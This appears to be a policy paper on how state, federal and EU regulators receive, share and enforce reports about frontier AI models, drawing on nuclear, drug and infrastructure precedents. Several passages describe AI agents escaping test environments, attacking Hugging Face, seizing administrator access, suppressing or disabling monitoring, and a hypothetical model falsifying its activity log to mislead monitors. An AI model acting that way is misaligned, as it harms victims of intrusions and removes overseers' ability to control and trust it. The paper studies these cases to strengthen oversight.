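New York changed the clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. It may weigh factors such as how severe an incident was, whether the danger continues and whether other agencies need to coordinate. The office must also consider sending the documents to the state's Attorney General. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended act as an attempt to align New York with California, so New York's drafters probably chose this difference deliberately.

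The Illinois General Assembly, by contrast, narrowed California's clause to incident reports, dropping reports from employees. But Illinois's need-to-know rule applies to the Attorney General's staff as well as to the agency, so those staff might also read the summaries.

| | Incident reports | Internal-use summaries | Employees' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Not named | Same as incident reports |
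| **New York** | Any government body | Any government body | No such reports in the act |
| **Illinois** | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Not named | Not named |

In the power-station example, New York's office could tell CISA the same day. It could also send the summary to California, which could compare it with its own copy to see whether the company had given the two states different accounts. It is unclear whether California could do the same for New York.

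New York's clause is looser about secrecy, though, because officials "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before they share a document, while California and Illinois require them to. Under the act, a "report" stays exempt from New York's public-records law after the office sends it to another government body, but that sentence omits "summaries". The main exemption for summaries already seems to cite the wrong section, so the legislature would do well to correct both at once. Even then, a New York exemption would not bind a federal agency or another state.

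### The case for wider sharing

Arnold and Llerena call it "confusing" that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. They argue partly that most of a report's expense comes from writing it, so a state that then restricts sharing has imposed the burden and lost most of the benefit.

Arnold and Llerena also think the federal government will usually be the main actor when a model threatens national security, as it was after Anthropic announced Mythos. States often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with such threats. Internal-use assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information about these threats, and they say this information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They would also like governors and legislatures to see reports, so that future laws respond to what companies are finding.

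The criticism applies to Illinois and, on the narrow reading, to California, but much less to New York. It is most convincing for information that another agency would act on, for example by repairing software or guarding against a theft. It is weaker for the annex on insiders, because CISA can protect a power station without knowing how many employees at an AI company failed a background check.

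Federal officials would also have to use the reports they received. They have kept their framework for examining models secret, even from companies that want to follow it, so a state that sent them a warning might never learn whether anyone read it. A single federal coordinator might help.

### Sharing across borders

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect companies' confidential information. Its fifth paragraph lets them exchange that information with regulators in countries outside the EU, if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States, because the European AI Office will soon hold information that could be useful for American public safety and cybersecurity.

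The American companies that build most frontier models could therefore report a theft to the EU, and the US government could learn of it from there. This would be an odd route, but it might sometimes be the only compulsory one, because the EU defines a serious incident more broadly than the state laws do.

The paragraph permits sharing but creates no agreements. Someone has to negotiate them, and it isn't obvious who would sign for the United States. CAISI has the most relevant skills, but it tests models and doesn't regulate them. New York's office looks more like a "regulatory authority", but a European official might doubt that one state's office counts as a country's regulator. Only New York's sharing clause is broad enough to let its officials send reports back. If reports went only one way, the Europeans might soon lose interest.

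Arnold and Llerena also suggest drawing on Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies what models can do and could advise American officials. Officials could sometimes get this advice without sharing a company's report. They could describe a model's behaviour, leave out the developer's name, and ask whether the institute had seen anything like it.

### What companies will write

Every additional reader makes a report more likely to leak, and may also change what the company writes. The industry's warnings about the 2015 law are the most direct evidence of this. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a coalition of 35 industry groups was pressing Congress to extend the law's protections. After those protections first lapsed, a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue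 After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, advised companies to keep reviewing how they shared information. The industry groups have an interest in legal protection, so their warning is weaker evidence than a count of what companies shared before and during the lapses would be.

Legal risk had the opposite effect on drug companies, which had to report serious reactions to their drugs. Fear of liability was one reason they sent the FDA thousands of reports that nobody needed. Legal risk seems to make companies say less when reporting is voluntary and send too much when it is compulsory.

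Internal-use summaries fall between the two, because the company has to send one but largely decides what goes into it. If more people can read the summaries, the company will most likely write them more vaguely. An engineer might write, "Our monitoring software did not run on the hacking tests," and a reviewer would act on that. A lawyer who expects a prosecutor to read the sentence might change it to "We continue to extend our monitoring to further activities," which could also be true but would not lead the reviewer to act.

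A limit on how other agencies can use a shared report would give a company's lawyer less reason to change the report's wording. The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) both have such limits. The reporting sections of the three state AI laws have none, so those sections would not stop a federal agency from using an incident report it received from California against the company in an unrelated case.

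The states could let other agencies use a shared report to prevent harm but not to punish the company for unrelated breaches. This limit would need exceptions, at least for serious crimes and for lies in the report itself. It should also cover only the report, as CIRCIA's does, and not the underlying facts. Otherwise, a company could disclose all its breaches in a quarterly summary and prevent investigators from using any of those facts against it.

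One state's limit would not bind federal prosecutors unless they agreed to it, so companies would still have some reason for caution. Asking for specific facts would help more. A company can easily soften a general statement about its monitoring, but if the form has a field for the share of tests the monitoring covered, its lawyer has to approve a true number, approve a false one or leave an obvious blank.

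### Anonymous summaries

A regulator can often share what it has learned without sharing the report. For example, other developers needed to know that agents could get out of a test environment and leave one another messages, and they could have checked their own systems without knowing that this had happened at OpenAI.

It is hard to keep developers anonymous when there are so few of them. If a yearly report said that a developer's agents had broken into a website that hosts AI models, readers would know which developer it was. Statistical offices often withhold a figure if only one or two companies contributed to it, and an AI regulator could do the same. If there were ten large developers, the regulator could safely publish that four let models start training runs without human approval, but it should be more careful with a figure that applied to only one.

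California's act requires a yearly report on incidents but doesn't prohibit other reports, so Cal OES might already be able to publish combined figures from the summaries. This is uncertain because the phrase "any reports related to internal use" could cover a report that Cal OES wrote itself. The legislature could settle this by adding that the rule does not apply to anonymised totals.

### Different readers for different parts

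*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with several levels of access. Government bodies would see everything, including plans for training runs. Other developers and independent experts would see information on risks, incidents and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. Developers would receive information only if they also contributed some, which would give them a reason to take part.

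Under the proposal, a cybersecurity agency might receive the reports on hacking and a biosecurity agency those on biology, which is an attractive division of labour within government. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Competitors would see safeguards but not product improvements, and a new method for making a model follow instructions belongs to both categories.

Their category of safeguards also includes security standards, staff screening and cases where these failed. Delaney and colleagues would put this information in the confidential annex on insiders, which is safer. A competitor can still learn that bribery tests are worth running without reading how another company's staff performed.

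The rule that only contributors receive information would work badly for victims. Hugging Face had no internal frontier model to report on, but it needed a warning more than any developer did. A regulator could keep the rule for routine exchanges between developers and drop it whenever a company is in danger.

### A duty to share serious warnings

The state laws set deadlines for companies to report incidents, but not for state offices to pass those reports on. A duty to share could fix this for the most serious cases, much as the IAEA's statute requires breaches to be reported to its Board and then outside the agency. The table gives an example of such a duty.

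| What the report reveals | Who hears | What they receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate danger to life, or a theft of model weights in progress | Police and the federal agency best placed to act | The relevant pages in full | 24 hours |
| An AI model has found a serious flaw in widely used software | The manufacturer and CISA | A technical description, without the developer's name | 3 days |
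| A model has got past its developer's controls in a new way | Other developers and government testing bodies | A description of the method, without the name | 14 days |
| A change across several companies | Governor, legislature and public | Combined figures | Yearly |

If OpenAI had reported its agents' unauthorised internet access by mid-June, Anthropic and Meta would have received a warning under the third row by the end of the month, almost two weeks before agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The warning would have given them a reason to check their own tests sooner, though it might not have prevented the break-in, which OpenAI was in the best position to stop.

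An office with two staff may put a report in the wrong row. Officials need less expertise to apply triggers they can observe, such as a model reaching a network that its developer had closed to it, than to apply a general test of severity. An official who is unsure could usually find out whether the case is urgent through a short call to a federal specialist, without naming the company.

A duty to share could also flood the other agencies with reports, as drug companies flooded the FDA. Sharing under the first two rows should be rare, so a regulator that did it every week would have good reason to tighten the definitions. The regulator could also keep a record of every document it sent, with the date, the reader and the reason, and show the company that record once the danger had passed. Companies would then know who had read their reports, and might be less inclined to write each one as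 if a prosecutor would see it.

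## What can the recipient do after reading a report?

The state offices that receive reports on internal AI models can do little with them except ask questions. SB 53 does not let Cal OES demand a company's test results, inspect its computers, fine it or order it to stop using a model. California's Attorney General can sue a company, and in November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but under laws older than SB 53. The European AI Office has much wider powers, though its strongest orders are meant for models on the market. By comparison, the FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone, and the NRC can order a nuclear plant to shut down immediately.

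An official can use these powers in order of increasing severity. Suppose a company's quarterly summary mentions that its monitoring software does not run on some hacking tests. An official could ask which tests. If the answer was vague, the official could demand the test logs, and then visit the company to see whether the software was running. The official could fine the company for a false answer. The official could also allow the tests only with monitoring switched on, or stop them altogether.

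A regulator needs intermediate powers as much as it needs its strongest ones. Without intermediate powers, an official who gets a vague answer has to either accept it or take drastic action on weak evidence.

| Recipient | Demand documents | Inspect | Fine | Restrict or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security (PCII) | No | No | No | No |
| Chemical plants (CFATS, until July 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
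| Cyber incidents (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | By subpoena | No | No | No |
| Drug trials (FDA) | Yes | Yes | Mainly through the courts | Yes |
| Nuclear material and plants (NRC) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear material (IAEA) | Yes, under its agreements | Yes, if the country lets inspectors in | No | No, but it can refer a breach to the UN Security Council |
| Cal OES | No | No | No | No |
| California's Attorney General | By subpoena | No | Through the courts | Through the courts |
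| European AI Office | Yes | Can test the model | Yes | Yes, mainly on the EU market |
| US federal framework for AI | No | No | No | No |

### How the FDA stops a drug trial

A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay or suspend a trial. During a full hold, the company cannot give the drug to new volunteers, and those already taking it normally have to stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. A partial hold covers only part of the work, such as a higher dose or a younger age group.

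FDA regulations let the agency put an early trial on hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it are not qualified, or if the investigator's brochure is misleading or materially incomplete. The agency can also do so if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. The FDA therefore doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous, and a company that submits too little information can delay its own trial.

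Unless volunteers are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the company first. If it puts the trial on hold, it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has another 30 days to reply, and the trial cannot restart until the FDA agrees.

In February 2021, for example, bluebird bio learned that a patient had leukaemia more than five years after receiving its gene therapy for sickle cell disease. The therapy uses a modified virus to insert a gene into a patient's blood stem cells, and the virus might have caused the cancer by damaging a gene that controls cell growth. The company announced on 16 February that it had suspended its trials, and the FDA then placed them on hold. The hold also covered trials of a related treatment for another blood disease, because the company made both with the same virus.

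The company examined the leukaemia cells and found that the virus had inserted itself into a gene with no known role in the disease. In March, the company reported that the virus was very unlikely to have caused the leukaemia. The FDA lifted the holds on 7 June, less than four months after the company's announcement. The agency approved the therapy in December 2023, with a prominent warning about blood cancer.

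An AI regulator could use a similar power on a model that got past its developer's controls. The company would have to stop using the model, or stop one risky use of it, until it found the cause and the regulator accepted its explanation. The hold could also cover other models trained in the same way. The 30-day limits would need to be much shorter, since a month is a long time in the life of an internal model. An AI company also can't always examine a model the way bluebird examined the leukaemia cells. OpenAI, for example, still had to weigh whether missing safeguards or bad training explained what its agents did.

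Letting a regulator delay the use of a model for lack of information would improve reports more than a fine would. If the regulator could stop staff from using a new model until it received an adequate assessment, the company would have a strong reason to carry one out. California's duty to summarise "any assessment" gives it no such reason.

### Inspectors and orders at nuclear plants

The NRC normally keeps at least two of its inspectors at every site with a working power reactor. They have an office there, and the operator must let them go unannounced almost anywhere its own staff can. If the plant reports a faulty pump, an inspector can walk over and look at it. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after a few years, partly so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. Kwon and Casper say AI regulation lacks inspectors like these.

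The NRC can also change, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. If safety requires it, the order takes effect at once and the company can ask for a hearing afterwards. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident, but the plant did not restart until 1989. The closest AI equivalent to the sleeping operators is a monitoring system that nobody has switched on. The state AI laws do not treat that as an incident unless something worse follows.

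Peach Bottom also shows the limits of inspection. The NRC had inspectors at the plant, but it only learned about the sleeping operators from a tip. An inspector inside an AI company would have a harder job, because thousands of agents may be working at once and most of their work is visible only in logs.

### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA has strong powers to look for missing nuclear material but cannot force a government to cooperate. In May 1992 North Korea gave the agency its first inventory of nuclear material and said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the site. Plutonium's composition changes as it decays, which shows roughly when it was separated from used fuel. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years, so it might have more than it had declared.

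American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites in North Korea that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and that waste could have settled the question. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked for a special inspection, which the agency can use when a country's reports and routine inspections are not enough. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military. The agency's Board gave it a month to accept. On 12 March North Korea instead announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

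The Board found on 1 April that North Korea had broken its agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

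The agency had understood the report, found the error in it and told the right people, but that was not enough. The refusal was still informative, because a country with nothing to hide had little reason to risk a crisis over two waste sites. An AI regulator should likewise treat a company's refusal to show a document as a reason to investigate further. The regulator would also be in a much stronger position than the IAEA, because a court can enforce an order against a company.

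### What infrastructure officials can demand

Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, CISA will be able to request information from a hospital chain that it suspects of hiding a cyberattack the chain should have reported. If CISA has no adequate answer after 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. If the chain ignores the subpoena, the US Attorney General can go to court, and a judge can punish the chain for contempt. CISA itself can't fine the chain or search its computers.

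CIRCIA treats companies that report on time much better than those that wait for a subpoena. Reports filed on time keep the law's protections, but if CISA has to subpoena a company and the answer suggests that the company broke the law, CISA can pass it to prosecutors or to the company's regulator. The state AI laws could easily copy this arrangement.

CISA used to have the full range of enforcement powers over chemical plants. It could inspect a high-risk plant, order it to fix a weakness, fine it for each day of delay and, if that failed, order it to close. CISA has said that it found at least one security gap in more than a third of its inspections. Since Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, CISA has been able to offer only advice and voluntary visits. But it still held the plants' old reports in a portal that a hacker broke into six months after the lapse. The plants still ran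 the risk of a leak, while the public had lost most of the benefit of the reports. An AI law with an expiry date should therefore specify what happens to the reports when the law expires.

### California's Attorney General

Under SB 53, Cal OES receives the reports, but the Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties, according to the legislature's digest, which the law firm Sidley reproduces. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to send a required report, making a false statement about catastrophic risk or not following its own published safety framework.

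Outsiders can help enforce the duty to follow a published framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI might have broken SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases. Nobody outside the government could check an internal-use summary in this way, because the summaries are confidential.

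Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August. On 29 September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office was not satisfied with the response, and it filed a lawsuit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

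During the investigation, OpenAI nevertheless told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the other incidents in the complaint. In one, agents got administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Other agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of the agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

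An internal-use report should have covered much of this. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A regulator with the power to demand documents could have asked for a list of such failures every quarter, without waiting for one to make national news.

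The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

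The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person the company misled. An injunction would matter more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. But suing is a slow way to impose restrictions. The state filed its complaint four months after the break-in, and the court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

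### New York and Illinois

New York's new office will have more power than Cal OES because it can ask for more information after an incident and write further rules. When Governor Hochul signed the act, her office said the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But Kwon and Casper's objection that officials cannot check the summaries applies to New York as much as to California.

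Illinois leaves most of the inspecting to the private auditors who start work in 2028. But its Attorney General also receives incident reports, so the state's lawyers will already have the report if an incident seems to break the law.

### The European AI Office

The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. The AI Office can now demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can then order the company to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

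The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can fine companies for refusing to give information or access as well as for breaking the main rules, so they have a strong reason to answer the office's questions.

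These powers fit internal models less well. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern the market, so a company that never sold its model has nothing to withdraw. The office could still order the company to reduce the risk, but it would have to show that the rules covered the model at all, which depends on the disputed reading of Recital 97. The powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the office will use them.

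### The federal government

Under the federal framework, companies volunteer access to their models before release, and officials cannot demand documents about internal use. The government can still stop a company's business by other means. De Mooy described how it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026. But it has no reliable power to find out whether such a shutdown is necessary.

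### California's November recommendations

California may soon give its officials far more to work with. Executive Order N-9-26, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, told the state's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts on four possible changes to the law. The State of California listed them in the order:

- placing independent assessors inside the laboratories of large developers for periodic audits
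- having outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent organisation would keep testing
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control

The agency published its recommendations in a report on 18 November. The table compares them with SB 53, using accounts from the Governor of California, Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

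| | Under SB 53 | Under the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for all AI developers |
| Outside testing | Not required | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | 15 days for most, 24 hours if life is in danger | 48 hours for most, 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk |
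| Emergency shutdown | The company decides | Companies must show they can do it, and the state can order it |
| AI that designs AI | No limit | The state can cap it, and companies disclose the computing power they use for it |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Employees | Also contractors and former employees |

The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or expertise. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. The report suggests that state officials could choose which auditor evaluates which company. This would help more than licensing because auditors would no longer need to please a company to get their next job.

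Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees that companies pay auditors and spend the money it raises on CalCompute, a public computing service. That would make each audit more expensive without paying for anyone at Cal OES to read the results. The surcharge would do more for oversight if it paid for reviewers first.

#### Support and objections

Many AI safety groups welcomed the report. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who praised its detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, who urged the state to turn it into law at once. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Anthropic was encouraged by the report's treatment of independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised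 to legislate for independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

The most general objection is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a month before the recommendations were published, and proposed starting with a requirement that companies disclose what they do. The objection is a good reason to keep technical standards out of the statute and let officials update them. It is a weaker argument against a power to inspect, which doesn't depend on how a model works.

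Newsom raised a different objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The new proposals respond by applying minimum standards to all AI developers, but that includes many small companies, which revives the worry about cost.

The shutdown power may also be less useful than its nickname suggests. The report describes several layers of intervention, not a single switch, and the state's order would apply when a company refused to contain its own system. In July OpenAI didn't refuse; it didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint. If the 48 hours had started with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, the company's report would have been due on 21 July, about a week after the attack ended. A shutdown order could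 still have protected a later victim, but to help Hugging Face, the state would have needed to know beforehand that the tests were running without monitoring.

The proposed cap concerns recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Read literally, this would not cover a company where one engineer approved everything the model proposed. The governor's office describes the measure as a power to set a limit, though Bullock called it a ban. A limit is more flexible than a ban but much harder to enforce, because officials would have to know how much of a company's research its models were doing and how carefully people checked it. Internal-use reports are the obvious place to get that information.

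#### Legal status

None of this was law in early December. Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). He did not name them, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom planned to issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any bill passed.

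Newsom would like the legislature to pass the bills in a special session so they could take effect quickly. But the new legislature meets on 7 December, and Wolffe thinks Becerra is more likely than Newsom to call a special session, if anyone does. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. The September order gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its application rules for independent assessors, so the state may have powers to require audits before it has approved anyone to carry them out.

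### Whether stronger powers make companies less candid

A regulator that can stop a company's most valuable project gives the company a reason to hide bad news. In autumn 2001, for example, the NRC was preparing to order the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that its operator, FirstEnergy, could check the reactor's lid for cracks. FirstEnergy persuaded the NRC to let the plant run until February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid, leaving only a steel lining roughly a centimetre thick to hold in the high-pressure water. FirstEnergy later accepted that prosecutors could prove its staff had misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million.

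The NRC had also been reluctant to use its own power. Its inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the company a financial loss had strongly influenced the decision to wait. Officials deciding whether to stop a leading AI company's main training run would face much greater pressure to avoid such a loss.

AveXis, a drug company owned by Novartis, behaved similarly in 2019. By March it knew that someone had manipulated data from animal tests of its gene therapy for babies with a muscle-wasting disease. It didn't tell the FDA until late June, after the agency had approved the therapy in May. The FDA still thought the therapy should stay on the market, but said it would have delayed approval to investigate if it had known.

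Yet drug companies send the FDA far more safety reports than it needs, even though any report could contribute to a hold. The company behind the sickle cell therapy suspended its own trials before the FDA acted. Nuclear plants also report many minor faults, though inspectors would probably notice some of them anyway. So a regulator's strong powers don't seem to make companies secretive in general. Davis-Besse's operator and AveXis both hid something when an expensive decision was close, and other cases may have gone undiscovered. An AI regulator should expect the least candour just before a company launches a model or starts a large training run, and do more of its own checking then.

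OpenAI's behaviour is harder to interpret. It published a detailed account of the break-in in August, the month Bonta announced his formal investigation, but Bonta says it gave his office very little in response to the subpoena. The company may have become more guarded because it expected a lawsuit. That would be a good reason to let a regulator ask routine questions long before anyone expects one.

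Regulators can also encourage honesty by penalizing companies less for failures they report than for failures they hide. The NRC may reduce or drop a fine if a plant finds a problem itself and fixes it promptly, and aviation rules go further by protecting many people from punishment when they report their own mistakes. A clinical hold is costly, but it isn't a punishment, and it ends when the company has dealt with the danger. An AI law could similarly impose no fine for a failure that a company reported on time, while still letting the regulator restrict the model until the company had fixed it. The law would reserve large fines for companies that knew about a failure and left it out of their reports.

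## Which body should receive the reports on AI models?

No existing body is well suited to receive these reports on its own. Cal OES has a legal right to them but little of the expertise needed to judge them. CAISI has that expertise but no right to receive the reports. In the most promising design, one public office would receive the whole report and pass the relevant parts to specialist agencies. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version. The main difficulty is that no such office exists, and most of the federal agencies that could house one also promote or buy AI.

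To compare the candid, suppose a developer files a report on an internal model that it does not plan to release. In the past three months, the model has found 14 serious flaws in a remote-access program that hospitals, banks and water companies use. In 9 of 600 tests designed to elicit misbehavior, it misled the software that monitors it, once by writing a false entry in its activity log. Forty employees can use the model without its hacking filters, and a confidential annex to the report describes how the company controls their access.

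The state laws would not treat any of this as an incident, because nobody was hurt and the deception happened in tests designed to provoke it. A state would learn of it only through a quarterly summary. The recipient should first ask whether the company has told the program's manufacturer about the flaws, since it may have hesitated if it wants to keep its model secret. The recipient should then find out whether the model also misleads its monitors during ordinary work. The two findings are more worrying together, because a model skilled at hacking is much more dangerous if the company cannot rely on its monitoring.

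### Why the recipient should be independent

A recipient may do nothing about a report that is bad news for it, even if it understands the report, protects it, shares it properly and has the power to act. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging a nuclear industry and regulating its safety. In 1964 the AEC began updating a 1957 study of the worst accident a reactor could have. The original study had estimated 3,400 deaths. The new draft, which assumed a much larger reactor, estimated as many as 45,000. The AEC did not publish it, and outsiders got the papers only in 1973, after threatening to sue.

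Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving its safety work to the NRC and its research and promotion to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC still considered companies' costs, as when it let the Davis-Besse plant keep running. But the split left out the government's nuclear weapons plants, which the Department of Energy went on to both own and police. In June 1989 FBI agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The comparison is rough, because military secrecy also kept outsiders away from the weapons plants.

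Several of the bodies that could receive the AI reports have a similar conflict. CAISI's aims include supporting the adoption of American AI, and its parent, the Commerce Department, runs a programme to export it. A bill in Congress would let the Department of Energy demand developers' code and model weights, but the department has made OpenAI, Anthropic and Google partners in its Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up science with AI. The security agencies use AI themselves. The European AI Office both promotes and supervises AI in Europe. Cal OES has fewer such ties, although it answers to a governor whose budget depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry.

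If an agency that buys or promotes AI also rules on these reports, nobody outside can tell whether it dismissed an alarming one because the danger was small or to protect a supplier, even if it acted honestly. But staff who use a model every day learn how it fails, so agencies that buy or promote AI could advise on a report, as long as someone else decides what to do about it.

### A state emergency office

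The best argument for Cal OES is that companies already have to send it their reports and that it routinely passes on warnings. A company that spills a dangerous chemical in California must call the agency's 24-hour warning centre, where staff who don't need to be chemists alert the local and state agencies that deal with spills.

This works for chemicals because the danger is usually obvious and people know whom to call. In the invented report, someone at Cal OES would have to recognise that 9 tests out of 600 matter, and the company's summary might describe them as "a low rate of monitoring inconsistencies". Cal OES could ask for the logs but not demand them. It is also doubtful whether SB 53 lets the agency send a summary to CISA, even though most of the hospitals using the program would be in other states.

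New York's office could forward the summary, but it would have as much trouble as Cal OES judging the deception unless it hired people who had worked with frontier models.

### A technical institute

CAISI would probably understand the invented report better than any other civilian body in the US government. It already tests models for hacking ability, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as among the first to sign a voluntary agreement. That year CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day.

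CAISI is part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so O'Brien and colleagues thought companies might worry less about reporting to CAISI. But a company can refuse to show it the logs of the nine tests. CAISI has a small budget and is vulnerable to political pressure, as the reported order to stop publishing its assessments suggests. Congress could give CAISI a legal right to the reports without giving it the power to punish companies. Companies could ignore that right unless another agency enforced it.

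### A security agency

*Under the Radar*, published in July 2026 by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes the most detailed case for sending the reports to the security agencies. It calls models that only a company's staff know about "undisclosed models" and estimates that in early 2026 they were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The June executive order covers models that companies plan to release. That month's export controls on Anthropic named two models, and by some reports a successor finished training in late June without being subject to any controls. The government also knows very little about companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

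The institute offers three ways to close this gap:

- officials could interpret the voluntary testing framework to include undisclosed models
- the president could require companies to give agencies access to a new model as soon as it equals or beats the company's best on the government's classified hacking tests
- companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices

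The monthly reports would include test scores, the computing power used for undisclosed models, and weaknesses in the models and the systems they run on. The best part of the proposal is that its threshold depends on what a model can do, not on whether the company plans to sell it. The proposal would cover both Anthropic's "Model 2" and the model in the invented report if they scored well enough.

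The America First Policy Institute is mainly worried about foreign theft, foreign-born staff and the government missing out on new hacking tools. A model that misled its monitors but hacked no better than its predecessor might not reach the threshold for reporting. The proposed contents of the reports do not mention misbehaviour, though they leave room for "other relevant metrics". The president may also lack the authority to make such reporting compulsory. President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report on their models relied on a law that officials had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry. O'Brien and colleagues warned that the order might not survive a legal challenge. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

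The NSA would be a strong candidate in terms of secrecy and hacking expertise. Its staff have security clearances and work on classified networks, although it has had some very damaging leaks. It would immediately understand the importance of the 14 flaws.

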